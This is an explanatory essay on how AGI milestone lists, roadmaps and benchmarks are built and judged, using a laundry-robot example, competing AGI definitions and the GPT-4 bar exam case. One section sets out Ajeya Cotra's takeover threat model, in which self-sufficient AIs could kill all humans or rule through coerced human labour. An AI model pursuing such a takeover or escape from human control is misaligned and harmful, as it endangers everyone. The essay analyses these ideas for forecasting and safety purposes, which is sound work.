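# How AGI milestone lists and roadmaps are judged, and what makes one meaningful

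## What milestone lists, roadmaps and benchmarks are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly the breadth of human mental ability. Researchers disagree about the exact definition, so a claim that a system is close to AGI is hard to check unless the speaker defines the term. A milestone list is one way to make such claims checkable. It consists of specific things a machine should do on the way to AGI, or conditions that would show AGI has arrived.

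People made such lists before the term AGI caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* The "coffee test", which many people attribute to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires only that a machine enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

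### What the lists are for

One use of benchmarks is to guide research. ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, guided work in computer vision. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), its creator Fei-Fei Li called large-scale object recognition the "north star" of the field.

Forecasters need lists to make clear which event they are predicting. If one person expects AGI in 2030 and another in 2060, they may disagree about technology or just be picturing different events. The forum post *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* collects candidate events, including a "point of no return" after which people who work on AI risk could no longer reduce it much. The post points out that they might lose that ability gradually, and that forecasting the point of no return depends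 on forecasts of narrower events. Milestones can serve as those narrower events. They can also give early warning, which is a main purpose of the essay *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities*, which proposes its own list.

A law or contract that attaches a duty to AGI has to let people work out when the duty begins. The term alone doesn't do this because people define it differently, and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all the definitions. A written milestone can state what has to happen before the duty applies.

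Finally, people use lists to settle arguments. The essay *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a cycle in which someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, a machine passes it, and people then decide that it never required intelligence. Once computers played chess well, for example, people called chess "just tree search". If both sides accept a list beforehand, it is harder to dismiss a test after a machine passes it. Dismissing the test can still be right, since people sometimes learn from a pass that the test was easier than they thought.

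These uses call for different levels of precision. A vague target may be enough to inspire a laboratory, but it would work badly as a contract clause.

### Four forms, and a robot that does the laundry

A company might want to sell a household robot that does the laundry. A commentary in The Robot Report, a robotics trade publication, breaks that chore into seven steps: emptying pockets, treating stains, sorting, washing, drying, folding and putting the clothes away.

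The company might start with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems at a given time. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates the ability a benchmark is meant to measure (the "phenomenon") from the task and scoring metric used to measure it. In the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. For the laundry robot, the phenomenon is folding skill, the task is to fold 200 garments laid on a table one at a time, and the metric is the share folded properly. Suppose the robot scores 95%.

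Benchmarks were originally meant for comparison, which is still what they do best. Raji and colleagues recount that in the 1960s and 1970s, buyers ran the same test programs on several computers to decide which to purchase. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says that the results companies report provide reasonable information for comparing models but little about real-world capabilities.

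A milestone is a stated achievement that people take to mark progress toward an end point. The company's milestone could be "the robot does a family's laundry in a house it has never entered". *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities* proposes a similar one, in which a robot walks into a random house, does laundry, cleans up and cooks a meal, over several tries in different houses. The robot may have about as much help as a new houseguest, such as a short talk with the owner about where things are.

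A roadmap is a milestone list that also shows how the steps depend on one another and lead to the end point. The word comes from industrial planning. IEEE's *Roadmaps (technology Planning)* describes a roadmap as a tool that maps the relationships among markets, products and technologies over time, and names Motorola as an early user in the 1970s. Garcia and Bray's *Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping* (1997) is a guide to the method from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. Planners set targets, look for alternative technologies, estimate when each could be ready, and recommend which to pursue. They later review and update the roadmap.

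On the laundry company's roadmap, the robot first learns to fold a garment that lies flat, then to pull a crumpled one out of a basket and flatten it. A second team can teach it to run unfamiliar washing machines at the same time, since that work doesn't depend on folding. The robot needs both sets of skills to do the whole chore. The company can draw this roadmap because everyone knows what finished laundry looks like. AGI researchers don't have such a clear goal, although a group of them tried to draw up a roadmap at a workshop in 2009. Arseny Moskvichev, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Science News that AGI is so poorly defined that there is no roadmap for reaching it and no reliable way to identify it.

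An acceptance criterion is the written condition under which a milestone, or AGI itself, counts as reached. For the laundry milestone it might read:

- An outside tester picks 20 homes at random, none of which the robot has entered before.
- In each home the robot gets a full hamper and a five-minute conversation with a resident.
- Within six hours the clothes are clean, dry, folded and in the right drawers, with no damage and no remote control by a human.
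- The robot succeeds in at least 18 of the 20 homes.

Criteria of this type exist for parts of the chore. In the trouser-folding task of *UMI-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, a full success requires a compact, stable and visually regular final state, with no large unfolded regions outside the intended shape. A judge still has to decide what "visually regular" means. Half of the 50 trials use patterned trousers instead of the familiar plain green or blue ones.

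| Form | Question it answers | What it contains | Who uses it | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Which system does better on these tasks now? | Fixed tasks and a scoring rule | Researchers and developers | Scores rise without the ability people care about |
| Milestone | Has this happened yet? | One stated achievement | Forecasters and research planners | A system meets the wording in a trivial way |
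| Roadmap | What has to come before what? | Milestones, their dependencies and often dates | Companies, governments and standards bodies | The end point is vague, or progress takes another route |
| Acceptance criterion | Does this result count? | A test, a threshold and the help allowed | Parties to contracts and bets, and judges of forecasts | The wording leaves a case open and people argue over it |

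### Why a score of 95% is not a distance

The company's 95% score counts only folded garments, so it doesn't mean that the robot is 95% of the way to doing the laundry. The test leaves out pockets, stains, stairs and drawers, and the robot would get the same score however well or badly it handled them. A rival that folds only 80% of the garments but already runs the washing machine and finds the drawers may well be closer to the end point.

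A 95% success rate is less impressive even for folding alone. If a load holds 15 garments and each fold succeeds independently with probability 0.95, the chance that the whole load comes out right is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46%. This is only a rough figure, because real failures are not independent (a robot that can't handle long sleeves will fail on most of them). Mistakes in early stages also affect everything that comes after, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) stress in *RoboFolDeX*, which tests robots on complete folding episodes, from taking a garment out of a basket to stacking it on a pile.

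A high score on one robot's task does not show how capable other robots are. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* reports a claim by the French startup Gobano Robotics that its machine folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours with a 99.5% success rate. Even if that figure is exactly right, the robot was built for this job and only took white towels from a heap and folded them. The same article describes home laundry robots as products for early adopters, and says that one of them, Neo, attempts chores while a human in a virtual-reality headset controls it.

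### Construct validity, human baselines and Goodhart's law

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test for things such as personality that they cannot observe directly. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high AIME score would therefore be poor evidence that a model can handle large numbers.

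Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models, and found that 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity. The reviewers coded only what each article reported, so the other benchmarks may still be valid, but their users have less evidence of it.

Raji and colleagues make a more basic objection, that a finite dataset assembled for a particular purpose cannot represent general ability. They compare "general" benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world, with rooms for carrots, tall things and things you find on a wall. The objection doesn't apply to a trouser-folding test whose makers claim only to measure trouser folding, but a list presented as a path to AGI can't easily avoid it, because AGI is by definition general.

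A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same task. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a score is good. The robot behind Gobano's 99.5%, for example, reached only 68% of a human worker's throughput. The choice of people also matters, since a professional laundry worker and a teenager would produce very different baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took the human test, how they were recruited, what the conditions were and how the test differed from the AI's. It also asks developers who have no human baseline to explain why and offer another reference point. Only 32.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared models with a human baseline.

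Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later generalized the point. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies it to AI. A benchmark works only while its scores track the underlying ability, and developers weaken that link when they train on data that includes the test items, report results selectively or tune a model to please its raters. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that schools have the same problem with teaching to the test.

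In *Learning to Fold*, for example, Larchenko (2026) describes how he won the simulation round of a garment-folding contest with a success rate of 79.63% after about three months of work, then found that his control program did not transfer directly to a real robot. When he shrank the simulator's camera images in two steps instead of one, a change a person would hardly notice, the success rate dropped significantly. The program had learned fine details of the simulator's images that raised its score but were useless outside the simulation.

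In the real-robot final, the team that had placed sixth in simulation came first, and Larchenko came second after roughly a week of extra training. The change in rankings alone would be weak evidence for Goodhart's law, because the final also used different scoring and the robots folded fewer garments. The image check is stronger evidence, although it comes from one competitor, who calls it indirect.

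### The parts of a milestone list

A milestone list has eight parts, and a weakness in any of them can spoil it. For the laundry robot they are:

1. The end point. "Does the laundry in any home" and "does all the housework" need different lists.
2. The items. An author who only thinks of folding will leave out pockets and stains.
3. The order. Some skills depend on others, and some can come at any time.
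4. The pass condition for each item, including the number of homes, the help allowed and the failures that the testers tolerate.
5. The adding up. If the robot passes five items out of seven, it is not obvious that it has come 71% of the way. The forum post *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* favours tracking milestones directly over combining them into one number.
6. What follows a pass. The company may move on to the next item, make the test harder or discover that the test was faulty.
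7. Who declares a pass. The company has a robot to sell, so an outside tester or the residents themselves may be more believable.
8. Who judges the criteria. Roboticists, forecasters and people who actually do laundry may disagree about whether 18 homes out of 20 was ever the right thing to ask for.

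## The end point: what a list is supposed to lead to

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed five tasks for judging whether a machine is an AGI. One is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen; the others involve films, novels, computer programs and mathematical proofs. How much a robot cook would show depends on what AGI means. If it means doing most paid work, cooking counts directly, because restaurants pay people to cook. If it means matching people at mental work, a system could qualify without being able to cook. If it means learning new skills quickly, testers would have to know how much practice the robot needed. And if the list is supposed to lead to machines that could survive without humans, cooking shows almost nothing, because machines on their own would have no need to cook. Researchers have seriously proposed all four end points.

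### Doing people's jobs

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to hours worked, wages or the number of occupations, and the definition doesn't specify whether physical work counts. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI more loosely as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work.

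Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed an "employment test" in 2005. Programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress would be "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines", as Jasmine Sun quotes him in *agi (disambiguation)*, her history of the term. Nilsson's lecture slides list sample jobs, including meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. A machine that could do two of those five acceptably would score 40% on this small sample. OpenAI's definition has no partial credit, and its "outperform" is a higher bar than Nilsson's "acceptably".

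An economic end point has the advantage that employers already know a lot about what good work looks like. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) points out two drawbacks of OpenAI's version. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined price. And a system creates economic value only once someone deploys it, so a law or a public backlash could keep a fully capable system from ever qualifying as AGI.

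### Levels instead of a finish line

Morris and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, propose a grid with two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. Above the "Emerging" level, testers would compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they would compare its written English with that of literate, fluent English speakers.

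| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General systems, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Computing with humans in the loop |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
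| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A general system's rating is the minimum level it reaches on most tasks. The language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding, but Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall because they were weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

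Many older definitions fit on this grid. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's charter definition at about the Exceptional level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, a view Morris and colleagues place at the Emerging level. Two people who disagree about whether a system is "AGI" may therefore agree about its level.

Under the grid, a system doesn't have to perform physical tasks to be an AGI, though an ability like cooking would make it more general. It must be able to learn new tasks and know when to ask for help. A successful demonstration is enough even if nobody deploys the system, a principle Morris and colleagues call "potential, not deployment".

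Morris and colleagues don't supply the set of tasks. They also decline to say what share of them a system must pass, although they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. Yet they write that a tester can show that a system is below a level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. These two ideas can conflict: if a system passes 95% of the tasks, its supporters can cite the high score while its critics cite the failures. Morris told Scientific American that finding the right tasks was still "an active area of research". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google, tries to narrow the choice with a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match.

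### Learning quickly

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn. A machine may not have, because its developers can give it as much skill as they like by building in knowledge of the game or supplying unlimited training data.

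Chollet instead defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure must account for the system's starting knowledge, its experience, and how far new situations differ from those it has already met. Suppose two laundry robots start with the same built-in knowledge, and both end up folding 90% of an unfamiliar kind of garment correctly. One practised on 50 garments and the other on 50,000. They would tie on a folding benchmark, but by Chollet's definition the robot that needed only 50 is more intelligent.

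In Chollet's formal definition, an "intelligent system" produces a "skill program", which is a fixed version of what the system can do at one task. If developers train a neural network to play a game, the trained network is the skill program and the training process is the intelligent system. Most milestones test only the skill program. Chollet concludes that no task shows intelligence by itself unless it consists of acquiring skills across a broad range of other tasks. The amount of practice a system needed is therefore part of a milestone's result.

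Chollet also denies that any intelligence is general in an absolute sense. People, for example, are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but they are much worse at finding the longest route and can hardly handle puzzles in four dimensions at all. He calls it "conceptually unsound" to aim for AGI in the absolute sense, and says researchers have to choose a scope of tasks and a threshold within it. He still considers human-like AI, with roughly the scope of human intelligence, a legitimate end point.

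Efficiency is harder to measure than it sounds. *A Matter of Time* (2026) extends Chollet's idea to biological agents and offers this first approximation:

V × ΔK / (C_data + C_energy + C_dev + C_time)

Here ΔK is the gain in competence, the C terms are the costs of data, energy, development and time, and V reflects how well the system keeps itself viable while it learns. To add up the costs, someone has to decide how much energy is worth an hour of practice, and a different choice could reverse the ranking of two systems.

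Learning speed may also not be all there is to intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people intuitively mean by the word. Sun raises the more practical concern that Chollet's own test consists of visual puzzles, while most jobs also require initiative, relationships with other people and adapting to change.

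### One system, several verdicts

A single system could meet some of these end points and fall far short of others. In a May 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan imagine a far more competent version of o3, an OpenAI model trained to search the web and use tools. Asked to play chess, this system downloads a chess engine and plays at a superhuman level, but it can't learn from experience unless its developers retrain it. Kapoor and Narayanan think it would plausibly meet some of the definitions that require better-than-human performance on many tasks. It would do badly by Chollet's definition, because the downloaded engine contains all the chess skill and the system has learned nothing.

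*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) does something similar with a real dispute. It checks the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against six families of definition.

| Family | What counts as the achievement | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Results on tasks | Supported |
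| Economic | Replacing human labour | Undecided without evidence of replacement |
| Capability levels | A place on a scale such as Levels of AGI | Not supported |
| Psychometric | A profile of mental abilities | Not supported |
| Skill acquisition | Efficient learning of new tasks | Not supported |
| Deflationary | No single achievement | Rejects the yes-or-no question |

The psychometric family includes the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which also uses a well-educated adult as its standard. Only the performance family supports the claim, partly because "outperforms on many tasks" is already a statement about performance. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so someone else might fill in the table differently today. But the exercise shows how two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether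 AGI has arrived. He expects that more test results alone won't end the dispute, because the definitions reflect different values.

### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

Kapoor and Narayanan go further and conclude from the variety of definitions that AGI is the wrong kind of thing to be a milestone. They think a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give nobody a reason to act differently.

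Kapoor and Narayanan think AGI will lack the two properties that made building a nuclear weapon a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project, though many people expect it to have both. The first is that the milestone was observable, because nobody can doubt that a bomb has exploded. The second is that it had an immediate impact, because the bomb contributed to a quick end to the Second World War and then changed the world order.

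They first argue that AI's economic impact won't be immediate. A new technology changes the economy only as people adopt it, and adoption requires products, training, new ways of organizing work, and laws. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet, and they expect the same of AI, however capable it becomes.

Kapoor and Narayanan make a related argument about catastrophic risk, based on a distinction between capability and power. Capability is a property of the AI system itself, its capacity to solve given tasks correctly. Power is the ability to change the environment, which depends on what people allow the system to do. For example, a system may be capable of writing difficult software, but it gains power when people let it order materials and direct experiments. Because people can withhold that permission at any level of capability, Kapoor and Narayanan see no critical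 point at which humans would inevitably lose control.

They then turn to observability. They sort definitions of AGI by whether each one refers to a system's impact on the world, its internals or its behaviour in controlled settings, and find a flaw in all three classes.

- **Impact.** OpenAI's charter definition belongs here. Kapoor and Narayanan like that a system which met it would unquestionably matter, but they say that it describes the state of the world and can't be tested in a laboratory. Whether an AI outperforms medical researchers, for instance, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. Human work also changes. As machines take over tasks, those tasks become cheaper and people move to others, so "most economically valuable work" is a moving target.
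- **Internals.** Some researchers care about whether a system really understands the world, reasons or learns as people do. Nobody can easily observe this. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, uses behaviour as a substitute, but developers have been able to build systems that pass such tests without the humanlike internals. AI may also transform society long before it is humanlike in every respect.
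- **Behaviour.** Most definitions rely on benchmark performance. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", for example, uses exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. The flaw they find here amounts to Goodhart's law, since developers will aim at the test.

People care about AGI because of its supposed effects, but those effects depend on what people do with a system after its release. Nobody can know at the time of release whether a system will have those effects, so people can meaningfully judge that it was AGI only in retrospect.

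### How much the argument rules out

The argument works well against a single threshold called "AGI" that is supposed to bring sudden change. Sun predicts that if a company announced it, people would argue online about whether it counted, while the outside world would look much the same as the day before. Scientific American reports that even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time".

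It is much less clear that the argument works against thresholds in general. A bomb had to have an immediate impact because it was meant to affect a war. A milestone meant to give people time to prepare should come before the impact. If a laundry robot succeeded in 18 out of 20 unfamiliar homes, laundry companies would have reason to change their plans even if most households didn't buy one for 20 years. The slow adoption that Kapoor and Narayanan expect would make such a milestone more useful because it would leave more time to respond.

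The claim that AGI can only be identified in retrospect also depends on defining it by its effects. If AGI means the Competent level defined by Morris and colleagues, testers who had agreed on the tasks could in principle determine whether a system qualified before its release. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that the test results wouldn't show how the system will change the world. That seems right, and it is a reason not to infer those effects from the milestone, but testers could still observe whether the system had reached it.

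The objection to behavioural definitions is strongest for exam questions, which developers can prepare for and which resemble few jobs. It is weaker for a long project in a setting the developers have never seen, because although they can game that too, the easiest way to pass is often to build something that works.

Kapoor and Narayanan themselves make an exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. They admit they could be wrong about it. If it turned out to be possible without limit, it could cause discontinuities, so they call for early warning systems. Such a system has to be triggered by something observable before the full effects arrive, so they accept that at least one threshold in AI development could be worth watching.

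They add that definitions of AGI don't capture self-improvement, and that either could come without the other. The first point is true of the definitions above, but *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) includes a "Self-Improving AI" level, two levels below "Full AGI". It requires a positive rate of improvement relative to resources for at least seven consecutive days in at least one area, with records of the changes that others can audit. Improvement that lasts a week might well stop soon after, so meeting the seven-day requirement doesn't show much by itself. Still, the scale shows that self-improvement can have its own threshold, separate from the one for AGI.

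Their explanation of why people disagreed about o3 also suggests using separate thresholds. They suspect that people had different kinds of work in mind, and that the gap between general ability and useful products varies widely across those kinds of work. If so, a forecaster would learn more by asking about travel booking, programming and medical research separately than by asking about AGI.

Even an arbitrary threshold can matter immediately if people agree to make it matter. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, attached legal consequences to AGI. Those consequences came from the contract, and they are not evidence of how capable an AGI would be.

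### A milestone chosen for a purpose

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI systems could take over the world, proposed a different end point in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She also considers "AGI" vague and tries to avoid the word, so she suggests watching for a completely self-sufficient AI population instead. She doesn't mention Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, but her proposal is a good test of how far their argument goes.

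This means a set of AI systems and supporting physical infrastructure such that, if every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely", or at least until they came close to hard physical limits. At first, robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. The AIs could perhaps make some more copies by running more efficiently on existing hardware, but eventually they would need new hardware, which means mining quartz, making silicon wafers, etching chips and building power stations. Over longer periods they would have to find new raw materials and invent new technology.

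Cotra chose this milestone because of its connection to one particular danger, a takeover in which AI systems kill every human. If they did so before they could maintain themselves, they would destroy their own means of survival, so they must become self-sufficient before such a takeover can succeed. Other kinds of takeover don't require self-sufficiency, since AIs might control the world while humans still did the physical work for them, perhaps under coercion. Cotra says developers shouldn't wait for obvious self-sufficiency before putting safeguards in place.

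Cotra's condition depends on deployment, unlike the levels of Morris and colleagues. AI systems might be able to run a power station and still fail the condition because humans had never let them and no suitable robots existed. Cotra regards this dependence on deployment as an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to automate their own operations as fast as they can once the technology allows it, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

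Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with Cotra here. They expect businesses to have strong incentives against using AI without adequate oversight, and think regulation can strengthen those incentives. The two forecasts don't quite contradict each other, since Cotra is talking about one fast-moving industry and Kapoor and Narayanan mostly about the whole economy. But Cotra's milestone, self-sufficiency, requires mines and power stations as well as software companies, and it's less obvious that mines and power stations would automate within a couple of years. If they take decades, the milestone will be late even if AI systems become capable soon.

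She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. That means if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably survive and grow for centuries. She guesses that many people who say AGI is already here would find this absurd, and she counts that in the milestone's favour. A good forecasting target should reveal such disagreements, which phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks" tend to hide.

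It would be hard to tell when the milestone had been reached, because nobody can remove all humans to find out. Cotra concedes that there will probably be an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research, robots are common, and humans still do a few jobs. It would be unclear whether those humans were irreplaceable. Observers could look for smaller signs, such as a chip factory that runs for a year without human labour, but the factory might still depend on people elsewhere in the supply chain. So her milestone has a clear purpose and a fairly clear meaning, but it would be harder to observe than a nuclear explosion.

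### Should AI research have AGI as its goal?

Even a well-defined end point might be a bad thing to aim for. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that AI researchers should give up AGI as their overall goal. They describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals, and say that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

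- The "illusion of consensus" arises when people use the same word for different goals and so never discuss the difference.
- "Supercharging bad science" means that vague concepts lead to badly designed experiments and claims that nobody can refute.
- "Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a choice about what society should want as if it were purely technical.
- In the "goal lottery", luck or incentives decide which goals researchers adopt. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give OpenAI's focus on economic value as an example.
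- "Generality debt" builds up when researchers promise a general tool and put off deciding what it should be general at.
- "Normalized exclusion" leaves affected communities and experts from other fields out of the decision.

They recommend that the field adopt more specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and include more people in choosing them. Asking for specific goals is compatible with using milestones. "A robot does a family's laundry in a house it has never entered" is a far more specific goal than AGI, and researchers can ask whether anyone wants it. The case for pluralism is an argument against a single list that claims to lead to the goal of the whole field, but it allows several lists with different end points.

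Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the objection that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better. They acknowledge that Morris and colleagues arguably reduce the illusion of consensus by separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks, and they can't rule out further attempts of this kind. But they think people value AGI as a goal largely because it promises one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific ones. They also think the words "intelligence" and "general" will attract hype however carefully researchers define them. Their position paper relies mainly on examples and earlier critiques. Many of the problems it describes, such as chasing benchmark scores, also exist in AI research unrelated to AGI, so it's hard to tell how much would improve if researchers dropped the term.

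Chollet's test is a difficult case for Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. Chollet created it because he thought the field was rewarding the wrong thing, and he wanted his definition of intelligence to serve as a "North Star" for more flexible AI. They doubt that such benchmarks do more good than harm, because a prominent test gives developers and the media another score to chase.

The field hasn't settled the matter since. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* still treats AGI as a milestone and calls precise measurement of progress towards it vital. OpenAI published new principles in 2026 that put less emphasis on AGI than its 2018 charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Aguilera Briones would keep the term for laws and contracts that already depend on it, but wants public institutions to be able to contest and revise the definitions that companies and researchers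 give them.

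## Choosing the items: proxy tasks, degenerate solutions and gaps

Once a list has an end point, it needs items that lead there. The 2023 essay that proposed the houseguest test for household robots also names four properties that an item should ideally have. It should be clear and easy to evaluate. It should relate to an important event, such as progress on a crucial ability or an effect on the economy. It should directly measure what people care about, rather than something that goes along with it in humans. And it should leave no room for a degenerate solution, which meets the wording without the ability that the item was meant to show.

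Judged by these properties, four candidate items might come out like this:

| Candidate item | Clear to evaluate? | Tied to an important event? | Direct? | Safe from degenerate solutions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the bar exam | Yes, there is a passing score | Only if it leads to legal work | No | Mostly |
| Publish a work of fiction | Yes | Hardly | No | No |
| Write a good novel | No, critics have to decide what is good | Yes, it requires a long, coherent project | Yes | Mostly, with competent critics |
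| Resolve a set share of randomly chosen requests on open-source software projects | Yes, the maintainers accept or reject each change | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

Fixing one weakness can create another. "Write a good novel" closes the loophole in "publish a work of fiction", but the word "good" makes the item much harder to evaluate.

### Chess and the bar exam

A proxy task is an easily scored task that stands in for the ability people care about. Early computer scientists wanted to know whether a machine could think. Thinking is hard to score, so they used chess, which has clear results and seems to involve reasoning when people play it well. But a program could play very good chess by searching through possible moves and estimating how favourable the resulting positions were. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial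 General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) points out that the program couldn't readily apply that skill to other problems without substantial reprogramming.

The bar exam, which most new lawyers in the United States have to pass, is a more recent example. In 2023 researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the Uniform Bar Exam, a version many states use. The model passed both the multiple-choice and written parts, and Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) put its score in the 90th percentile of test-takers. OpenAI publicized the same figure.

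Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to trace the figure's source. OpenAI didn't give one, and the organization that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The figure roughly matches a chart from the February 2019 sitting of a similar exam in Illinois. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and repeat takers score much lower. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups.

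| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test-takers | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July figures come from another Illinois chart. For the other two groups, Martínez estimated the average and spread of first-time takers' scores from official data, assumed that the scores followed a bell curve, and calculated what share of them fell below GPT-4's. For people who passed, he counted only the scores above the passing mark. (The abstract of his paper gives the 48th percentile for this group instead of the 45th.)

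Martínez also doubted the essay scores, because the graders had no official rubric and reported no training in grading bar exams. Still, GPT-4's reported score was 298 out of 400, and most states that use the exam require 270, so the graders would have had to be wildly wrong for it to have failed. The original researchers reject his lower ranking, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

Even if GPT-4 did belong in the 90th percentile, that wouldn't have shown that it could practise law. The bar exam covers general legal principles, while a lawyer needs to know the law of a particular state. Answering multiple-choice questions also isn't part of a lawyer's job. People take the exam without books, but Martínez notes that GPT-4 had learned from so much text that it was effectively taking it open-book.

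The exam also gives test-takers all the facts they need in a booklet, while a practising lawyer has to get them from a client, remember them for months and avoid making any up. Examiners don't need to check whether a human candidate can remember last week's meeting, because almost anyone who can learn enough law to pass can do that. GPT-4 passed even though it had no long-term memory and often stated false things as fact. Newer models may be far better at legal work, but passing the bar exam would still be weak evidence of that.

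Failing a proxy task can be more informative than passing it. A robot that can't fold a shirt on a table can't do the laundry, but one that can fold the shirt may still be unable to do the rest. Failure is informative in this way only when the proxy is a necessary part of the real task. Failing at chess doesn't show that a system can't think, because many people who think well can't play chess.

The essay describes a related pattern in forecasts. People have often been too pessimistic about when AI would master artificial tasks, but notoriously too optimistic about self-driving cars, which have to work on real roads. Self-driving cars are only one example, so the pattern may not be general. If it is, a list of proxies will tend to make AI look closer to the end point than it is.

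### Meeting the wording

*The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, published in 1984, is a collection of stories, poems and imagined conversations by a computer program named Racter. One passage begins, "Happily and sloppily a skipping jackal watches an aloof crow." Racter would have met the milestone "an AI publishes a work of fiction" almost 40 years before GPT-4. But the book attracted attention because a computer had written it, and it probably wouldn't have found a publisher otherwise.

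Racter met the milestone without showing the ability it was meant to test, because the wording required publication but not good writing. The bar exam problem was different, since GPT-4 did answer the questions and the mistake was to infer too much from its answers.

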